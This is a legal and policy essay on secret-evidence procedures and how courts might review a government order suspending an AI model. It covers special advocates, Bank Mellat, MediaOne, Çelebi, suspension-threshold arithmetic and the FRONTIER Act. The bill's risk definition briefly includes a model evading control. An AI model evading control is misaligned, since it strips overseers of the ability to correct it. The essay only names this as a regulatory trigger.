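EU judges must give secret evidence less weight if the person it concerns could not answer it, while American judges often read classified files with only the government's lawyers present. Britain appoints a security-cleared barrister, called a special advocate, to contest the evidence on behalf of the person who can't see it. India's Supreme Court examined that system in 2023 but preferred to exclude secret documents from a case. In 2025, however, a Delhi judge upheld an order against a company on evidence that none of its lawyers had seen.

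### A closed material procedure, step by step

Before 2013 British governments usually protected a secret document in a civil case by claiming public interest immunity. If the judge agreed that secrecy mattered more than disclosure, neither side could rely on the document. This sometimes left the government without a defence, and Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court clarifies use of closed material procedure* explains that it had to settle a growing number of damages claims. Parliament responded with the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, which lets a civil court use evidence that one side never sees. In a case brought by an AI developer, the procedure would work like this:

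1. A minister or any party asks the court to allow the procedure, or the judge proposes it. The judge must find that the case would otherwise require someone to disclose material that would damage national security, and that the procedure serves the fair and effective administration of justice.
2. A government law officer appoints a special advocate to represent the developer's interests. The two can talk freely at this stage, because the advocate hasn't seen the secret material.
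3. The government gives the secret material to the judge and the special advocate. From then on the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the developer, and the government can object. The developer can still write to the advocate, who may only acknowledge the letter.
4. The special advocate argues that the developer should see more of the material, or at least a gist. If the government won't disclose something that the judge says it must, the judge can stop it from relying on that point.
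5. The court hears the open evidence in the ordinary way. For the secret evidence, the developer and its lawyers leave, and the special advocate questions the government's witnesses.
6. The judge gives an open judgment and, if some of the reasons depend on secret evidence, a closed one that the developer can't read.

Special advocates were already doing this work in immigration and terrorism cases. Clarke (2009), in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others*, said it included "testing and probing the evidence".

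The 2013 Act requires the judge to keep a document secret from the developer if disclosing it would damage national security, however badly the developer needs it. Under public interest immunity, the judge can weigh that need against the damage to national security.

### The minimum that a person must learn

In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), usually known as *AF (No 3)*, Britain's highest court, the House of Lords, heard appeals from three terrorism suspects. They were under control orders, which restricted their daily lives without a criminal trial. Nine judges unanimously held that such an order breaches the right to a fair hearing if it depends "solely or to a decisive degree" on material that the suspect hasn't seen even in summary (Macdonald, *New Judgment*, 2009). The suspect must know enough to give the special advocate effective instructions, according to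 The Times' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009).

The judges were following the European Court of Human Rights, which had given the example of a man accused of attending a terrorist training camp. If the government states the place and dates, he can offer an alibi without learning who informed on him, but if it makes only general assertions, his advocate has almost nothing to work with. An AI developer told only that its model "failed a confidential test" has the same problem.

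The Home Secretary later revoked some control orders rather than disclose more. Outsiders can't tell whether the secrets were too valuable to reveal or the evidence was too weak to defend.

The *AF* minimum doesn't apply to every case. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance claimed discrimination, and the Supreme Court held that the government didn't necessarily have to give him a gist. His job was at stake, but not his liberty. The case of a company that has lost its main product falls between a control order case and a security clearance dispute. The closest precedent favours the company. In 2010, the Court of Appeal applied the *AF* minimum to a bank that the Treasury had shut out of the British financial market.

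### Bank Mellat

That bank was Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank. On 9 October 2009 the Treasury, without warning the bank, directed every firm in Britain's financial sector to stop doing business with it, alleging that it was connected with Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The direction took effect immediately but would lapse unless Parliament approved it within 28 days.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), six of the nine justices held that the Treasury should have heard the bank before issuing a direction against it. Fairness requires a prior hearing when an order targets a particular business, unless the statute excludes it or a warning would be impractical or defeat the order's purpose. The bank could rearrange its affairs just as easily after the direction, so the Treasury had gained little by giving no notice. The right to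 sue afterwards was an inadequate substitute because the direction harmed the bank immediately. The dissenting justices said that Parliament had laid down a detailed procedure with no prior hearing, and that judges shouldn't rewrite it.

The Court also held, by five votes to four, that the direction was irrational and disproportionate. The trial judge had found that the risk was inherent in banking and no greater at Bank Mellat than at comparable banks, so the majority considered it arbitrary to single the bank out. The majority was also troubled that the Treasury's justification in court differed from the one ministers had given Parliament. The minority thought the Treasury deserved more latitude and had good reasons for not acting against every Iranian bank.

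This second ruling would help a developer that argues other models can do the same thing. The American courts in *DJI* and *Forsham* gave that kind of argument little weight, but it was decisive in *Bank Mellat*. The developer would still have to show that the risks were similar, which is what officials disputed about Fable 5.

The justices had also held a closed hearing, after disagreeing about whether they could. UK Human Rights Blog (2013) reports that they learned nothing new from it. A government can therefore be wrong that secret evidence is essential, but judges may have to read the evidence to find out.

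The Treasury had used a statute written for the financial sector, and no British statute appears to give ministers an express power to suspend an AI model. In a grave emergency they could try the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations, but these lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament hasn't approved them. If Parliament created a power over AI models, *Bank Mellat* would be a strong precedent for a prior hearing. Its ruling on irrationality might be a weaker precedent, because the 2008 Act expressly required the Treasury's directions to be proportionate and a new statute might not.

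### MediaOne and the sealed envelope

Media One is a news channel whose owner, Madhyamam Broadcasting, received a ten-year permission to broadcast from the Indian government in 2011. The owner applied to renew it, but the Home Ministry refused security clearance, and on 31 January 2022 the broadcasting ministry revoked the permission. Officials gave no reasons. They said the refusal relied on "sensitive and secret" intelligence, which they gave to the High Court of Kerala in a sealed cover that only the judges could read.

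A single judge and then an appeal bench read the file and upheld the order. The bench admitted that it could not tell the nature and gravity of the issue from the file, but it saw clear signs of a threat to security and public order.

India's Supreme Court reversed them. In *Madhyamam Broadcasting Limited versus Union of India*, Chandrachud (2023) set out a test for a government's claim that it must keep evidence secret for national security. The court asks whether any material supports the claim, and whether a reasonable, prudent person would draw the same conclusion from it. Chandrachud called this one of the lowest standards of reasonableness, and accepted that officials know more about security than judges do. The government still failed the test, because it had merely asserted that national security was involved and argued that every report by an investigative agency is confidential.

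Chandrachud then described the file in a public judgment. The Intelligence Bureau had objected that the channel criticised the security forces, the courts and a citizenship law. It also listed shareholders who supposedly sympathised with Jamaat-e-Islami Hind, an Islamic organisation that was not banned, but the file contained no evidence linking them to it. Officials had read similar reports before granting clearance in 2011 and had thought them too weak to justify refusing it. The Court held that criticising government policy is not a security threat and ordered the ministry to renew the permission.

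Chandrachud reviewed the evidence for sufficiency, since he asked what the file could support and heard no witnesses. But the case shows how much judges can miss when they read a file in private. Two courts had read this one without hearing a response to it and thought it serious, but the published description makes it look very thin.

The judgment criticises evidence under seal mainly because the affected party can't correct mistakes in it, and because the judge may have to leave out the reasons for the decision, which makes an appeal harder. Chandrachud quoted Lord Kerr, a British judge, who warned in 2011 that evidence "insulated from challenge may positively mislead." Chandrachud preferred public interest immunity because under it the government can't use any document it withholds, so it has a reason to claim secrecy only for what needs it.

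He placed special advocates in the middle of his comparison. They protect the excluded party better than a sealed cover does, but they still let the government win with evidence that the party can't see. He borrowed part of the idea and held that a court could appoint a neutral lawyer (an *amicus curiae*) to argue for disclosure in closed hearings about immunity. Like a special advocate, that lawyer must stop talking to the excluded party after seeing the document.

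If an Indian ministry suspended a model because of a secret test, it would have to disclose at least a usable summary of the test or defend the suspension without it. A serious objection is that when the test is the only proof of a real danger, excluding it could put a dangerous model back online. Chandrachud answered that a judge can order disclosure where the case can't go on without the document, and that the parties can often work from a redacted version. That seems adequate for most model tests, but not when any useful summary would reveal a new method of attack.

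### Çelebi

On 15 May 2025 India's aviation security bureau revoked the clearances of two companies in the Turkish group Çelebi, which handled baggage, aircraft and cargo at Indian airports. India and Pakistan had stopped fighting days earlier, and Turkey had publicly supported Pakistan. The bureau had renewed the clearances for five years in late 2022. It revoked them without giving reasons or holding a hearing, although its own rules allow a cancellation only after "giving the entity an opportunity of being heard" and for written reasons.

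In *Celebi Airport Services India Private Limited versus Union of India* (Datta, 2025), Judge Sachin Datta of the Delhi High Court read the intelligence in a sealed cover and dismissed the companies' case. He found "compelling national security considerations", including a need to rule out espionage and the misuse of logistics in a conflict. He held that the material was too sensitive to exclude from the case, show to the companies or even give to an *amicus*.

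Datta distinguished *MediaOne* because it concerned opinions on television, while ground handlers have access to aircraft and secure areas. That difference makes the danger much easier to believe, but it doesn't explain why the companies got no summary. Chandrachud had assumed for the sake of argument that the security concerns were genuine, and still held that a summary of reasons is part of an irreducible minimum. Datta also stated the gist of the concern, espionage and misuse of logistics, in a public judgment, so it is hard to see why officials couldn't have told the companies as much in May.

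Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site, reports that Çelebi told the court it was not the Turkish government. The company could have offered evidence about its ownership or proposed limits on what information left India. Neither would necessarily have changed the outcome, since a foreign government can also put pressure on a private company.

Datta read the hearing requirement narrowly. He noted that the rule sets no consequence if officials skip the hearing. That is a weak reason to excuse them, since the rule has no exception for emergencies. His stronger argument was that a 2024 statute separately lets the bureau's head issue security directions.

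It is unclear whether the two companies appealed. On 31 July, the Delhi High Court (2025) followed Datta's ruling when it dismissed a petition from another Çelebi company.

Judges in the same court have been stricter in other cases. When a charity challenged the cancellation of its registration to receive foreign money, the Home Ministry withheld its "security inputs" even from the judge, who set the cancellation aside (Jha, *Delhi HC slams MHA for not disclosing "secret" inputs*). In September 2026 another judge held that officials may rely on an adverse police report to refuse a passport, but she ordered a fresh decision because the applicant, a student in Australia, had not had a fair chance to answer the report (NDTV Profit, *Delhi HC Upholds Passport Denial Based on Adverse Police Verification Report*, 2026). Both cases were less urgent than that of an airport operator during a military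 crisis. A judge would probably see a case about a frontier model that officials think is dangerous as closer to the airport case.

### Do special advocates make findings more accurate?

A special advocate should improve on a judge reading the evidence alone, because the advocate's job is to look for mistakes. Having one would have been useful in Kerala. A special advocate can also obtain disclosures that let the excluded party find mistakes for itself.

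The benefit is hard to measure. The 2013 Act requires yearly reports on how often courts use the procedure, but neither these figures nor the government's win rate would show how often an advocate changed a result. The advocates' accounts are probably the best guide, although advocates have an interest in getting better resources for their work.

Special advocates have been critical of the Justice and Security Act 2013. When the government proposed it in 2011, they complained of late disclosure, the ban on talking to the excluded party, and having no practical way to call their own evidence. In 2021 a group of 33 sent a joint submission to Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who was reviewing the Act's first five years (UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021)). Ouseley finished his review that December, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of closed material procedure in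 the Justice and Security Act 2013*. The government did not respond until 2024.

Angus McCullough, who had been a special advocate in *AF (No 3)*, found the government's response inadequate. He wrote in *Washed-up* (McCullough, 2024) that the government seemed to have deliberately avoided consulting special advocates about it, and he refused to return to the role until ministers carried out Ouseley's recommendations. The UK Government says the procedure properly balances open justice with national security, but that balance weakens if experienced advocates won't take cases.

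The procedure may also make secrecy too easy, because a government that classifies a whole test report can still rely on it in the closed hearing. A special advocate therefore has to make up for more secrecy than there might otherwise have been.

### What an AI evaluation would require

Suppose that a British court held a closed hearing on the report of 46 dangerous answers out of 50. A good barrister would ask how many attempts the testers had made and who had graded the answers, but couldn't tell a working recipe from a useless one. A chemist could expose the report's fault quickly, because only two of the 46 answers were useful and any three the chemist picked would include a useless one. The special advocate would mainly need a chemist with a security clearance, and the complaint of 2011 suggests that such a person would be hard to get.

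Some errors show up only when somebody repeats the test. To do that, an expert needs the questions, the full transcripts, the grading program and the version of the model that the government tested, with the same filters and settings. If the expert typed secret questions into the developer's own system, the developer could read them in its logs. The expert would probably have to use a copy of the model inside a government facility, and the developer would have to trust officials with the weights.

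Finding an independent expert could be harder than getting one cleared. Many people with the right skills work for AI companies or for government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute, whose report might be in dispute. A court could avoid the wait for clearance, and some of the difficulty of finding independent experts, by having a panel of outside experts vetted in advance.

The ban on communication may do less damage in an AI case than in a terrorism case, because model tests tend to have familiar faults. Before the advocate sees the secret evidence, the developer can provide a list of questions about the number of attempts, the filters, the baseline and whether a human checked the grades. A terrorism suspect who doesn't know the allegation can't prepare the advocate nearly as well.

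Quirks specific to the model would still cause trouble. If the expert noticed that the model gave oddly different answers to the same question, the developer's engineers might know why, but the advocate would need permission to ask them. The government would see the question first and learn which weakness the advocate had found. A judge could reasonably allow the question anyway, since asking why a model contradicts itself needn't reveal anything about nerve agents.

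## Comparing the cases: which standard should apply, and when

A special advocate may find a flaw in a secret test, but whether that changes the result depends on the standard the judge applies. The table compares 14 disputes. Times run from the government's decision to the ruling.

| Case | Factual trigger | Evidence the affected party saw | What the court checked | Time to ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
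| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US | "Unacceptable risk" of foreign military-intelligence use | At most a spoken account of the jailbreak | Nothing | No ruling | Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days |
| People's Mojahedin, US (2010) | Terrorist activity, or the capability and intent for it | A redacted summary, after the decision | Whether the file could support the finding | 18 months | Sent back, but the group stayed listed |
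| Al Haramain, US | Links to designated terrorists | Late, incomplete reasons | The file and the procedure | 8 years | Designation upheld |
| Xiaomi, US | Affiliation with the Chinese military or state | A two-page memo, after it sued | The file and the statute's meaning | 8 weeks | Designation blocked |
| TikTok, US | Risk that China would demand user data | The public evidence only | Whether Congress's fear was reasonable | 9 months | Law upheld |
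| Hesai, US | Contribution to China's defence industry | Unclassified evidence, after the listing | The procedure | 22 months | Right to reply, but Hesai stayed listed |
| Anthropic, California | Supply chain risk from "an adversary" | The whole record, after it sued | Motive, procedure, statute and undisputed technical facts | 23 days for a temporary block, nearly 6 months for judgment | Designation set aside |
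| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | Risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product | The reasons, after the decision | The file, the procedure and the statute's meaning | Nearly 7 months | Designation upheld |
| Portland troops, US | President "unable" to enforce the law with regular forces | The government's sworn declarations, in court | What had happened, at a trial | 7 days for a temporary block, about 6 weeks for judgment | Deployment blocked |
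| Phenformin, US | "Imminent hazard" to public health | The regulator's estimates, with a public hearing beforehand | Whether the decision was arbitrary | About 3 months | Suspension stayed in force |
| Kadi, EU | Association with al-Qaeda | A one-page summary | Whether officials had proved their reasons | Nearly 12 years | Freeze annulled |
| Bank Mellat, UK | Connection with Iran's weapons programmes | The open evidence, after the direction | Fairness, and the reasons for singling out one bank | Over 3 years | Direction struck down |
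| MediaOne, India | Threat to national security | None | Whether the file could support the finding | 14 months | Permission restored |
| Çelebi, India | Threat to national security | None | A secret file that only the judge read | Under 8 weeks | Revocation upheld |

How long review takes seems to depend more on the kind of evidence than on the standard. Review under the accuracy standard was slow in Kadi's case, but the judge in Portland tried the facts in about six weeks. Al Haramain waited eight years for a court to decide only whether the file was good enough. If the judge could get the questions, the transcripts and a copy of the model, a test of an AI model would be closer to Portland's public protests than to the secret intelligence behind Kadi's listing.

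No judge in the table had an expert repeat a technical test. In California the technical facts were undisputed, and the judge in the phenformin case did not resolve the scientific dispute. A developer that wants a court to find out whether a model is dangerous would therefore be asking for something new.

### How sure should an official be?

Part of the answer is arithmetic. An official should suspend a model if *p*, the probability that the finding is right, is above the threshold *C* / (*C* + *L*), where *C* is the cost of suspending a safe system and *L* is the harm that a suspension avoids if the finding is right. Suppose that *C* is $0.2 billion a week and *L* is $5 billion a week. The threshold is 0.2 / 5.2, or about 4 percent. (All the figures here are illustrative, because nobody has good estimates for a real model.)

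The length of the order affects the threshold only if *C* or *L* changes from week to week, and both probably will. *C* rises as customers who would have waited a week sign contracts with a competitor. *L* falls as defenders repair the weaknesses that the model could have exploited, or as other models gain the same ability. If *C* has reached $0.5 billion a week by the twelfth week and *L* has dropped to $1 billion, the threshold is 33 percent.

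The availability of a narrower remedy also raises the probability of harm needed to justify a complete suspension. Suppose that blocking cybersecurity questions from unvetted users costs $0.02 billion a week and avoids $4 billion of the $5 billion in harm. That measure is worth taking once the probability of harm reaches 0.5 percent. A complete suspension would avoid the remaining $1 billion for another $0.18 billion, so it is the better choice only above 18 percent. An official who never considers the narrow measure will wrongly use the 4 percent threshold.

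Suspension can also take a tool away from the people who fix software. Krikorian, chief technology officer of Firefox's maker, Mozilla, reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. Let *D* be the weekly harm from flaws that defenders fail to fix because they have lost the model. They lose it whether or not the finding is right, so *D* adds to the harm of a mistaken suspension and reduces the benefit of a correct one. The threshold becomes (*C* + *D*) / (*C* + *L*). If *D* is $1 billion, the threshold is 23 percent. If *D* is larger than *L*, suspension does more harm than good even when the finding is certainly right.

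| Measure | *C* ($ billion a week) | *L* ($ billion a week) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suspension, first week | 0.2 | 5 | 4% |
| Full suspension, twelfth week | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| Narrow restriction | 0.02 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Full suspension instead of the narrow restriction | 0.18 more | 1 more | 15% |
| Full suspension that also disables defenders | 1.2 | 4 | 23% |

*D* may be smaller than the bug counts suggest. According to Krikorian, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 bugs in open-source projects by late May, and developers had patched 97 of them. With so many known bugs still unpatched, going three weeks without the tool that finds more may not matter much. The loss would be greater if defenders also use the model to write the patches.

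### What a positive test proves

An official also needs to estimate *p*, which is different from the test's accuracy. Suppose 5 percent of new models have a dangerous ability, and a test detects 90 percent of those models but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and 45 of those test positive. But 95 of the 950 safe models also test positive. Only 45 of the 140 positives are dangerous, so a finding based on one positive test is right about 32 percent of the time.

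A second test with the same error rates would flag an average of 40.5 of the 45 dangerous models and 9.5 of the 95 safe ones, so a finding of danger based on both tests would be right 81 percent of the time. This assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently. If both teams use the same faulty grading program, many safe models will fail twice. If half of the false alarms recurred, a model that tested positive twice would have only a 46 percent chance of being dangerous.

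After one positive test, the probability that a model is dangerous is below the 42 percent that American judges, on average, equated with reasonable suspicion, but far above the 4 percent threshold for a first-week suspension. After two independent positives, it exceeds the 73 percent they equated with clear and convincing evidence. A statute that required the danger to be more likely than not would therefore stop an official from suspending a model after one positive, even when the expected benefit was many times the cost.

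The arithmetic can't replace the legal standard, though. In this example a new model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it, which is already over the threshold. An official who followed the rule literally would suspend every new model, but the law prevents that by requiring specific evidence. A negative test result cuts the probability from 5 percent to 0.6 percent, which is a good reason to test a model before release, when few people depend on it and a delay does less harm.

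### The argument for sufficiency

Waiting for better evidence can cost more than acting on poor evidence. After one positive test, leaving the model online for two weeks while someone runs a second test would cost an expected $3.2 billion (two weeks at 32 percent of $5 billion a week), compared with $0.27 billion for suspending it. A judge can decide on the first night whether a report of 46 dangerous answers out of 50 would alarm a reasonable official, but finding out whether the answers were dangerous takes longer.

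Part of the finding may be impossible to prove in court. Nobody can show, for example, that a criminal group will use a jailbreak next month. A judge can only ask whether the forecast follows sensibly from what is known, which is close to the sufficiency standard even if the judge calls it something else.

The government can also resist a full trial on grounds of secrecy, because each additional expert who reads a new method of attack might leak it. Some harms are irreversible. Commerce could restore access to Fable 5, but nobody can recall a pathogen after an attacker releases it, or model weights after a thief copies them. This supports a very low evidentiary threshold on the first day, but it doesn't explain why a court should still be looking only at the file three months later.

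### The argument for accuracy

A judge who sees only the government's file can't tell what officials left out. If officials run ten independent tests on a safe model, each with a 10 percent false-alarm rate, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will be positive. A file that contains only that positive result will look reasonable. An official who wants an excuse to punish a developer can therefore keep testing until a result comes back positive. Under the accuracy standard, the developer could ask how many tests officials ran, and an independent repeat of the positive test would probably come back negative.

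Technical claims about a model are also better suited to strict court review than most intelligence is, because an expert with the same version and settings can repeat the test, perhaps within a week.

A suspension can also do damage that lasts after it ends. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that the June order gives other countries a reason to develop their own AI models or find other suppliers. Customers who leave may not return even if officials later admit a mistake.

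The standard also affects whether officials test further. If one plausible report can sustain an order indefinitely, they have little reason to commission a second test, because a negative result would weaken their case. Requiring them to prove their case by a deadline encourages them to commission one.

### A short order, then proof

The need for speed is a strong argument at first, but it is weak after a month because someone could have repeated the test by then. The arguments based on one-sided files and lasting loss get stronger over the same period. These changes suggest a staged standard, which aviation law already uses in part. The government could suspend a model at once on evidence that meets the sufficiency standard, but the order would end after perhaps 30 days unless the government proved the facts behind it.

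The statute would need to specify which facts the government must prove. For the extension, these should be what the model did, in what conditions, and how much that adds to what an attacker could already do. "More likely than not" is a reasonable standard of proof for these facts, because a careful repeat test will often establish them with much greater certainty. The prediction that somebody will misuse the model should only have to be reasonable, as under the EU's *Tetra Laval* approach. If the government also had to show that catastrophe was more likely than not, it would have to restore a model with a 45 percent chance of causing one.

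In the worked example, one positive test would justify the first order, but by the twelfth week it would fall just short of the 33 percent threshold. A second independent positive test would justify an extension. The exact timing depends on invented numbers, but the pattern probably holds more widely, because the government ought to have better evidence by the time it needs it to justify suspension.

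A judge at the second stage would still face a hard decision. If nothing bad happened while the model was offline, the order may have worked, or there may never have been any danger. Like the official who suspended the model, the judge may also fear being blamed for an attack if it is available. If the second test is inconclusive, a narrow restriction would be sensible.

The most serious weakness of this scheme is that an order may never reach the second stage. The June order lasted 18 days, less than the scheme's first stage. An agency could use each short order to pressure the developer into commitments, then withdraw it before having to prove anything. Withdrawing the order would usually end any lawsuit as well.

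A statute could reduce this problem by making the government go to court within a few days of any suspension, so that review doesn't depend on the developer's willingness to sue. It could also require the government to publish a statement of its evidence even if it withdraws the order, and forbid a second order on the same facts. None of these measures would stop a developer from settling in the first week, which will often be sensible for the company.

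Serial renewal is the opposite problem. If officials can extend a 30-day order just by signing another, it becomes a permanent ban that never has to meet the accuracy standard. Requiring new evidence for each extension helps, but it could also end a justified order, because a danger that officials proved in the first month may still exist in the fourth without any new evidence of it. A better rule would require officials to prove the danger at the first extension and check that it remains at each later one.

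### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the two-stage *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk, present or impending, that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from weapons assistance, from certain attacks or crimes carried out without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading control.

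The definition sets no minimum probability, and the Secretary doesn't have to weigh the harm a suspension would cause. Elsewhere, however, the bill has independent reviewers weigh the probability and size of a model's benefits against those of its risks when they assess the largest developers' safety measures. Applying the same test to emergency orders would bring them close to the threshold rule.

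The bill would also weaken the defence that Anthropic used in June. It excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for general-purpose AI. A developer could cite a textbook, but probably not a competitor's chatbot. This prevents the developers of two equally dangerous models from each using the other's model as a defence. But it also lets the Secretary suspend one model while the other remains available to attackers.

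Under the bill, the process runs as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a "preliminary determination". The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too imminent. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
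3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with a written finding that includes its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times on a new finding about the current facts.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which asks whether it is arbitrary and capricious.

The second stage requires more paperwork than the first but does not apply the accuracy standard. Nuclear licensing also uses the phrase "adequate evidence", where it means something like probable cause. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer, whereas a grounded pilot's case goes to a judge from a separate agency. Sharing all the information would be a major gain for developers, and the clause has no exception for classified tests, so the government would probably ask Congress for one.

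Another clause gives a Secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish testing methods. A final order must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods that bear on the danger, and the assessment must use those methods.

The whole June episode would have fitted inside the first stage. Anthropic might not have had a hearing decision by day 18. No court could have reviewed the order by then, except on a claim that the section itself or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A provisional order that lapses without a final one might never get ordinary review. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and identify any fix that would work, with a copy to Congress within three days. That would have answered much of Anthropic's complaint about the letter. He also could not have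 reissued the provisional order without materially different facts.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes one possible source of independent evidence, licensed reviewers whom the largest developers would have to hire. The reviewers would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they concluded that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a report would support an order better than a phone call from a competitor, but the Secretary could still act without a reviewer's report.

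Supporters have also found gaps in the bill. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that officials could raise this figure but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the emergency power won't cover them. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, wants officials to have tools for closing safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The threshold rule supports that request, because a narrow restriction that imposes little burden makes sense at a much lower probability of catastrophe than a shutdown does. The bill requires the same finding for both.

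The bill's future is uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte.

### Other proposals

Days before the June shutdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to block models. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the power to aviation regulation and would limit it to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Officials could act only "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against political favouritism. The essay sets no deadline for an order and doesn't describe how courts would review one.

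A policy framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay offers several options. In one, the agency has to sue for any remedy, except that it can impose a provisional one if a catastrophe is imminent. The provisional remedy ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. Of these proposals, this one best addresses a developer's reluctance to sue, because the order expires if the government does nothing. In another option, the agency needs either a specific violation, such as a missing evaluation, or a conclusion by the developer or an independent evaluator that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency can't act on its own assessment of risk.

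That second option would prevent an order based only on a classified government test. It would also suit Anthropic, because developers choose their own evaluators under the framework. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may look for lenient evaluators and suggests assigning highly rated ones at random. But if the government has the only test that reveals a danger, it would have to persuade someone else to confirm the result before it could act.

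Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a new AI security review agency. When a credible and acute threat appears, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before issuing a temporary order. Independent validation and a written decision would follow within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, and orders would lapse if officials missed a deadline. Rasser would match the remedy to the problem, from a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak up to an emergency order for an acute threat.

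Three days is very little time to evaluate a frontier model. Rasser answers that the agency would check one specific claim against results it already had from a mandatory 30-day pre-release review. That seems realistic for a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported. It would work less well for a kind of danger the earlier review hadn't looked for. The agency would also need far more people than CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which Rasser says has roughly 30 staff.

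The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* recommends a higher standard. Officials would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending a widely used model, and would have to send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. Read literally, "ongoing" would require the government to wait for an attack to begin. That standard suits a model that is already causing damage, but it would prevent suspension when it is most valuable, after a test reveals a danger and before anyone has exploited it.

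| Proposal | Trigger | Evidence | Deadline | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Third-party assessment | None given | Not described |
| Anthropic's framework (options) | A specific violation, including an evaluator's finding of significant risk | Evaluations and the developer's own reports | A set period for provisional remedies | A court must uphold the remedy |
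| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Arbitrary and capricious, for final orders |
| Rasser's agency | Credible, acute threat | 72-hour check, then independent validation | 30 days for a written decision | Yes, but no standard given |
| Atlantic Council | Broad, ongoing harm | Written finding, with new evidence for renewal | 30 days | An appeal, with no standard given |

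None of these proposals clearly requires a judge to decide whether the technical finding is true. The independent validation Rasser proposes comes closest, but it would be part of the executive branch's process.

### Objections to any such power

Some critics think a power to block models is too dangerous to create. Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that companies would capture an agency that approves models and that politicians would use it to punish their opponents. An opinion piece in CyberScoop opposes bills that would in effect require developers to build kill switches, arguing that the switches would weaken systems the economy depends on. One such bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

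The kill-switch objection is weaker for models that run on a developer's own computers. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours without a law requiring a kill switch. The objection is stronger for AI agents inside banks or power grids, where an attacker who took control of the switch could do serious damage.

The fear of political abuse is harder to answer with the threshold rule because the rule relies on officials estimating *p* honestly. Suppose officials suspend nine safe models for every dangerous one, each for four weeks. With the original figures, the nine mistakes cost $7.2 billion and the correct suspension saves $20 billion, so the power is still worth having. If *L* is only $1 billion a week, the correct suspension saves $4 billion and the country would be better off without the power. These sums also leave out the harm done when developers stop criticising the government because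 they fear a suspension, which doesn't depend on how often officials use the power.

But if Congress refuses to create a new power, officials can still use existing laws, as Lutnick did with export law. Londoño concludes that the resulting system is in some ways worse than formal licensing, because nobody knows the standard or how to dispute a decision. Despite the risk of capture, Londoño therefore asks Congress for a statute that applies only to significant risks and puts clear limits on regulators.

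The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an order that bypassed that section. But the restriction depends on the government's reason for acting, so an official could describe the danger as diversion to foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, and argue that export law still applied. The court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.
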